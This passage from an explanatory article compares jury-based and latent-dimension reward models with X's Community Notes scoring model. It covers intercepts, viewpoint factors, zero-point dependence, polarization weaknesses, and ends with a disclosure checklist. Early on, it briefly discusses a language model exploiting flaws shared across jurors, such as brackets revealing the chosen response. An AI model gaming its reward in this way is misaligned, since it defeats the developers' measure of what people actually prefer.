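Freedman specified both the basis and the jurors, so the demonstration doesn't test whether a basis learned from real annotators would produce a useful jury. If personal terms don't improve predictions of new choices, as Eldagla and colleagues found on two real datasets, a jury's vote means little. Freedman also suggests that a diverse jury would be harder for a language model to exploit than a single reward model. This is plausible for flaws in one juror's weights, but all the jurors share the same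 embeddings and basis. A flaw there, such as the brackets that revealed the chosen response in the *LoRe* experiment, could affect every juror's vote.

The proposal bounds how far a jury can lag behind the population. If jurors come from the last ω periods and values move by at most δ per period, using jurors from earlier periods adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the error. With five periods and δ = 0.1, that is 0.2, on top of estimation and sampling errors. The bound applies to distances between weight vectors of length one, so stretching an axis changes the bound even if every vote stays the same. A jury could also satisfy the bound but miss a new concern that the six dimensions leave out.

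### Removing a viewpoint factor in Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, already applies a related method on a large scale. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The basic model predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes the constant μ as how readily people in general call notes helpful, i_u as the user's leniency, and i_n as the note's helpfulness. The factors f_u and f_n each represent a viewpoint, the user's and the note's, as a single number, and their product captures agreement between the two. The program fits all of these terms by minimizing squared error plus penalties on large values, with a heavier penalty on the intercepts than on the factors. It then uses i_n to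 decide which notes to show.

For example, suppose that users sit at −1 or 1 on the viewpoint axis, and ignore μ, leniency and the penalties. If everyone at 1 rates a note 1 and everyone at −1 rates it 0, the model fits these ratings with an intercept i_n = 0.5 and a factor f_n = 0.5. If 90% of the note's raters sit at 1, its average rating is 0.9, but its intercept is still 0.5. A note that both sides rate 0.8 has an intercept of 0.8 and a factor of 0, so it ranks above the first note.

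A note's intercept describes how a user at zero would rate the note, so it depends on who counts as neutral. If we add k to every user's position, the predictions stay the same only if each note's intercept becomes i_n − k·f_n. The sign of the axis doesn't matter, because (−f_u)(−f_n) = f_u·f_n and the intercept stays the same. With two factors, a rotation wouldn't matter either.

Suppose 80% of users are at 1 and the rest are at −1. With zero midway between the sides, the one-sided note has an intercept of 0.5. If zero is the average user's position instead, the two sides are at 0.4 and −1.6, and the same note has an intercept of 0.8. In the real program, the penalties determine where zero falls. They pull users' positions towards zero, so the mix of users affects which notes appear.

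X has added a lot to this basic model. Community Notes runs several versions on different subsets of the ratings, for example separating countries where the program is well established from those where it is new, and then reconciles the results. It fits narrower models for some topics, where a general viewpoint axis works less well. It also locks a note's status after two weeks. X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). More recently, Community Notes has added a test of a "Gaussian Model" that could show more helpful notes, and a check against randomly sampled raters, which makes coordinated rating harder.

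X publishes its code and data, so outsiders can refit the model. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refit it with two viewpoint factors on data from June 2026, ordering the axes so that the first accounts for the most disagreement. The intercept still separated published notes from rejected ones. But leaving out a real second factor can distort intercepts. If a note divides people on the second axis and 80% of its raters come from the side that likes it, a model with only the first axis may count that support as general helpfulness.

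The method's main weakness, which follows from its purpose, is that an accurate note on a partisan claim may get a low intercept because only one side rates it highly. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) examined 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings, together with measures of ideology in 13 countries, and concluded that polarizing content gets too little moderation. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful, and found that it suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful ones.

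A small group of users also has a large influence. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that these users produce a disproportionate share of the ratings, return repeatedly to posts by the same authors, and are more polarized than other participants. The penalties increase their influence because they pull the estimates for users with few ratings more strongly towards zero.

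After accounting for viewpoint, the basic model treats all raters alike, although some judge quality better than others. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) lets raters differ in how strongly their ratings respond to a note's quality. This resembles Lauderdale's treatment of legislators and has a similar problem of scale. Doubling every rater's sensitivity to quality and halving every note's quality leaves the predictions unchanged, so the model needs a convention to fix the units.

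A developer could borrow the method by fitting personal terms and then training on the shared direction alone. This would correct for differences in which annotators judged which pairs, but it wouldn't guarantee approval from every side, because the shared direction is an average, like a note's intercept. Ignoring penalties again, a note that one side rates at 1 and the other at 0.2 has the same intercept as one that both rate at 0.6.

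### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes a reward built from latent dimensions should disclose:

- the rule that combines people or axes and, if it uses the axes, what fixed their direction, sign and units;
- how the developer scaled each person's rewards, and what this assumes about strength of preference;
- who the annotators or jurors were, how many choices each made, and how the penalties affect those with few;
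- where the zero point lies, if the reward is an intercept;
- whether the personal terms improved predictions of new choices;
- how often the preferred response changes under rotated axes, another reasonable scale or another voting rule.
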